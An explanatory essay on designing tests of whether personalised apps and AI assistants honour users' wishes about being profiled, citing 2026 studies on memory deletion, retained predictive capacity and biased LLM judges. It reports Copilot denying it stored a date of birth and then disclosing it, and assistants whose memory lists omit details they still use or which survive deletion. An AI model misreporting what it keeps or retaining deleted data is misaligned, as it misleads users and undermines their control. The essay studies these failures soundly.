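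Clicks can mislead in the same way. Tucker analysed a field experiment on a social networking site that gave its users more control over their personal information halfway through. Advertisers kept using the same data, but people became nearly twice as likely to click on advertisements whose wording included personal details. Click rates did not change for advertisements that used the data only to choose their audience. Perhaps people had never noticed that those advertisements used their data, so they had no worries about them that the new settings could relieve.

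### Four versions of one app

A better test would vary what the app can predict separately from what it shows, and tell people the truth about both. Suppose volunteers let a music app use their listening history. A high-capacity version turns the history into a profile that forecasts their moods. A low-capacity version keeps a list of their favourite genres and deletes the rest. Each version either displays its guesses above the playlist or doesn't. All four combinations choose songs only from the favourite genres, so nobody has to accept worse music to avoid the forecasts.

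Each volunteer tries every version for a week, in random order, and rates from 0 to 10 how far they endorse the way it treats them. The researchers then explain what each version could infer and how often it was right, and collect the ratings again. Marit and Jonas might give these scores:

| Version | Marit, before | Marit, after | Jonas, before | Jonas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High capacity, guesses shown | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
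| High capacity, nothing shown | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Low capacity, guesses shown | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Low capacity, nothing shown | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

Before the explanation, Marit and Jonas both rate the high-capacity app 4 when it shows its guesses and 8 when it doesn't, so nobody could tell them apart by their ratings. The company would hide the guesses and assume both users were satisfied. After the explanation, Marit's rating of the silent high-capacity version drops by 5 points and Jonas's by 1. Both also rate the silent low-capacity version 1 point lower, perhaps because people dislike being told what an app could infer. Subtracting that point leaves a drop of 4 for Marit and none for Jonas. Once informed, Marit rates the high-capacity version 3 whether or not it shows its guesses, while Jonas rates it 4 with the guesses and 7 without.

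The explanation shows Jonas that the app knows things about him, which could upset him too. The researchers can reduce this risk by telling people how often the app guessed right, such as "your mood on four evenings out of five", without telling them the guesses. They can also wait a week before asking for the second set of ratings.

A company might object that the researchers caused the harm they measured. In the model of defiance in which secret forecasts do no harm, Marit loses nothing until somebody tells her about them. The researchers could prepare for this objection by asking volunteers at the start, among many other questions, whether they would mind an app that could forecast their moods but never showed them the forecasts. If Marit said yes, the researchers only told her that something she already objected to had happened. If she said no and then minded, it would be hard to know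 whether she had formed a new preference or had failed to imagine how it would feel.

Showing the guesses may also increase what the app can predict. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a loop in assistants with memory. The assistant mentions a detail from an earlier session, the user confirms it, and the assistant's summary of the new session records the reaction. When the researchers removed only these mentions from an answer, most of the answer's effect on the user's next message disappeared. In the music study, the profiles should stay fixed during each week, because otherwise the versions that show their guesses would have more information to guess from.

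Single ratings also vary too much to classify one person. If each rating typically varies by 1.5 points from day to day, the comparison that gave Marit a drop of 4 has a standard deviation of 3, because it combines four ratings. Asking four times in each condition would halve that to 1.5. The researchers would have to collect all the ratings that precede the explanation before giving it, since they can't make anyone forget it.

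### Has the capacity gone?

Suppose Marit, now informed, asks the app to stop predicting her moods, and the mood playlists disappear. To find out whether the company can still predict her, researchers need evenings that played no part in building her profile. They also need three profiles to try on those evenings: the one the company holds after her request, an untouched copy from before it, and one from an account that never supplied her history. Each profile forecasts whether she will choose sad music that night. Then

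retained share = (accuracy after the request − accuracy without her data) / (accuracy of the untouched copy − accuracy without her data)

Suppose the untouched copy is right on 80% of the evenings and the profile without her data on 55%, so her data added 25 percentage points. If the profile is still right on 78% after her request, the company has kept 23 of those points, or 92% of what her data added. At 57%, it has kept 8%. The comparison with 55% is necessary because the hour and other people's habits make anyone partly predictable. The untouched copy is what Marit asked the company not to keep, so the researchers should run this test with volunteers who agree to it, or with invented accounts.

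In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on invented secret codes, though without an untouched copy. One assistant received a code and stored a summary of its memory before the researchers deleted the original message. A matched assistant never received the code. In a test with a small language model, the first assistant still gave the code in about two thirds of cases when asked for it directly, and the matched assistant never did. In another experiment, only the parts of the code remained, in separate records, with a rule for combining them. Three models still rebuilt the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

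The recovery stopped once the researchers deleted or rebuilt every summary that had drawn on the message. Because they had designed the summary to copy the message word for word, the two-thirds figure isn't an estimate for any commercial assistant. But a tester who checked only that the original message was gone would have passed every case.

An assistant can also stop repeating a fact while its memory still contains traces of it. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, removed single exchanges from a model's memory and compared the result with a rerun of the conversation without that exchange. The model revealed fewer deleted answers than when it was only told to forget them, but an attack designed for each record could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never contained that record.

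Researchers could also look inside the model, using simple classifiers called probes, but a successful probe doesn't establish that the model internally represents the user. Probes have been trained to read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chat model's internal activity, with scores above 0.9 out of 1. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the wording of the user's messages gives nearly the same scores without the model. A probe that detected sadness after Marit's request might likewise be picking it up from the message she just typed, so the researchers should also run it on the account without her history, using the same message.

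### Other subjects, other days and real money

A company could reduce the retained share to zero by forgetting everything about everybody, without its app having learned what Marit wants. The researchers should therefore also measure how accurately the app predicts things she didn't mention. If the accuracy of its mood forecasts falls from 80% to 57% while its accuracy in predicting which new albums she will like stays at 75%, it has applied her request roughly where she meant it to apply.

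Assistants can easily apply a request too widely. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests this with 100 scenarios from 25 areas of life. An assistant that had stored a wish such as "keep it brief" left critical information out of later answers on matters the user hadn't had in mind. On questions that depended on the user's own values, two models with neutral memories never chose an option for the user without explaining the trade-off, but they did so in 80% to 95% of answers after someone had planted a preference in their memory. Similarly, an assistant asked not to guess how Marit feels might fail to warn her that a new medicine she asks about can cause low mood. She would have no way of noticing the omission, so testers need to include questions where leaving something out would do harm.

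People's answers also vary from one day to another. When ten people repeated their judgments for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* after three days, they preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%), counting weak preferences as well as clear ones. That is well above the 41% or so expected if they had answered at random the second time, when "about the same" was also an option. With only ten people, though, the true figure could easily be 57% or 79%. Agreement was 58.6% where they had first found one answer only slightly better.

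Those were preferences between two answers. Endorsement of being predicted may be steadier, as Ashton and Franklin expect of meta-preferences in general, but none of the studies described here measured it. The researchers could repeat the informed question after three days and again after three months. If Marit's ratings fluctuate, the researchers can't rely much on a single answer from her. If they rise steadily, she may have decided that the forecasts are harmless, or she may have given up, and the researchers would have to ask her which.

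So far, the volunteers have been able to object without giving anything up. To change that, the researchers could pay each of them £20 and offer to sell them changes to the app. Each person states the most they would pay for a change, and the researchers draw a price at random. Anyone whose limit is at least as high as the price gets the change and pays the price drawn. Because a person's answer doesn't affect the price, they gain nothing by exaggerating. Jonas might offer £5 for neutral titles and nothing for deleting the profile, while Marit might offer £9 for deletion.

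Marit might still be paying because she fears a leak. To test that, the price list could include an option in which an independent laboratory holds the data and makes the forecasts less accurate before the company sees them, so that they are right on 57% of evenings instead of 80%. Marit would say how much she would pay for this rather than have the same laboratory pass on the forecasts unchanged. Making the forecasts worse does nothing to protect the records, so someone who feared only a leak of her listening history would have no reason to pay for it. Paying for it would come closer to showing an objection to accuracy itself than anything in the studies described so far, although some people might pay because they feared how the company would use accurate forecasts. The amounts are hard to compare between people, since £9 means more to a student than to a surgeon, but one person's offers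 for different changes can be compared.

### Why a language model cannot stand in for the volunteers

Automatic judges can favor answers with memory much more than people do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model chose the answer with memory in 67% of pairs and a scoring model in 81%, while people chose it in 45%. Companies will still be tempted to let a language model answer for volunteers, because testing with people takes months and a lot of their patience. People's inconsistency tends to average out over many judgments, but a bias like this doesn't, so even a million automatic judgments would give a precise but wrong answer.

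The researchers couldn't remove the problem with better instructions. When they gave the language model explicit criteria, including when to leave memories out, its agreement with people's choices rose by only 1.5 percentage points, to 59.6%. When they withheld the memories from the scoring model, it stopped favouring answers that used them, but still agreed with people only 58.8% of the time. With the memories, it agreed with people least often (37.5%) on answers written by Gemini, in which people most often rejected the use of memory.

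Automatic judges are much better at questions of fact. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) used one to decide whether an assistant's reply disclosed a particular detail about a user, and it agreed with human labels 99% of the time. A language model can therefore check whether an answer mentions Marit's divorce, but testers would have to ask Marit whether she minds.

Current benchmarks for over-personalization have a similar limit. To build RPEval, Feng and colleagues had a language model write everyday questions and then, for each one, stored preferences to fit a chosen label, such as "ignore". Human checkers agreed on about 92% of the cases they reviewed. The correct label is therefore what a sensible stranger would think the question calls for. An assistant passes if it suggests slow music for sleep despite a stored preference for strong rhythms, whether the user was glad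 that preference was stored or had no idea it was there.

Jiang and colleagues based PersonaMem-v3 on real behaviour, using data that creates each simulated user by pooling and resampling the histories of about ten similar people. This protects privacy, but it leaves no actual person who could say whether they endorse the preferences inferred for the simulated user. The method also treats repeated engagement as stronger evidence of a preference, so someone who watches divorce videos every night and wishes she didn't would be recorded as having a well-established preference for them.

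The benchmark includes requests in ordinary words, such as telling a feed to stop showing a subject, so it can test whether a system complies with a user's stated wish about how the system treats them. Such a wish is a second-order preference in the wider sense. But a feed would pass if it stopped showing the subject while still predicting the user's interest in it. Benchmarks like these are still useful for catching bad systems, since an assistant that can't keep a user's hobby out of its answer to a tax question is unlikely to handle subtler cases.

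### Which results would count as failure?

The researchers should set the pass marks before they see any results. These are suggestions, and one could defend stricter or looser ones.

| Check | The system fails if |
|---|---|
| Informed ratings | it keeps a silent high-capacity profile of people whose rating of it falls, once they know, by at least 2 points more than their rating of the silent low-capacity version |
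| Retained capacity | more than 10% of what the user's data added to its forecasts survives the request |
| Subjects | its forecasts on matters the user didn't mention become clearly worse, or it withholds something the user needs |
| Repetition | it drops an explicit request because of later clicks or one lukewarm answer |
| Real cost | it gives neutral titles to people who would pay for deletion |

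The researchers shouldn't average these results, because an average could hide a failure on one measure. An app that did perfectly on everything except retained capacity, where it kept 92%, is the kind of app the test is meant to catch.

A company could pass most of the checks by never forecasting anyone's mood. That would respect Marit's wishes, but the app would have learned nothing about her, and outside the study Jonas might miss playlists that suited his evenings. The researchers can tell that a system has learned only if it treats Marit and Jonas differently, each in the way they endorse once informed.

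### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can do a fair amount of this testing with only a customer's access. In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each, chose unusual details that an assistant would be unlikely to guess, and worked them into ordinary conversations. They then compared the list of memories each assistant shows its user with its answers to questions about each detail. When the assistants had not been asked to remember anything, the lists contained, on average, 21 percentage points fewer of the details than the answers did. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude.

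Such gaps matter because users rely on the list to decide what to delete. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* quotes OpenAI's help page from early 2026, which told users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Asking the assistant isn't a reliable check either. In Jarin and colleagues' tests, Copilot denied having stored a date of birth and then disclosed it in reply to a different kind of request.

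The researchers also deleted all chats and memories and waited 48 hours. ChatGPT still disclosed the detail in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions, and Copilot in 23.8%, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini, although Gemini disclosed a few details in reply to less direct requests. These figures come from free accounts and only two invented people. Some of the details, such as living with a partner, are fairly easy to guess, so the test would be more convincing with a second account that had never received them, as in Saleh and colleagues' design.

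Outsiders can study what a feed or a mailer shows, even though they can't question it. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that ordinary language models could infer people's private attributes from the advertisements they saw. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) recovered private information from the choices that personalized assistants made. A tester could create 100 accounts that behave like people in unhappy marriages and 100 that don't, have them all ask for less prediction, and let a model guess each account's group from its feed. If the model is right about half the time, the feeds no longer reveal the difference, but if it is right 80% of the time, the system is still using what it inferred.

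This method would also detect camouflage, such as advertising nappies beside a lawn mower so that the selection looks random. If nappies appeared in nine out of ten mailers sent to pregnant women, but only one out of ten sent to other shoppers, comparing a few dozen mailers would reveal the pattern.

Outsiders could also collect ratings before and after an explanation, using histories that people export themselves, as Monteiro and colleagues did with ChatGPT users. The explanation would then describe what the outsiders' own model could infer, which may be more or less than the company's model can.

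These tests can prove that a company has kept something it should have given up, but they can't prove that it hasn't. A company might hold a full profile of Marit's moods and use it only to set the price of advertising, or not use it at all. Questioning an assistant or comparing feeds wouldn't reveal that profile. Marit still objects to it, and only someone with access to the company's stored data could tell her whether it exists.
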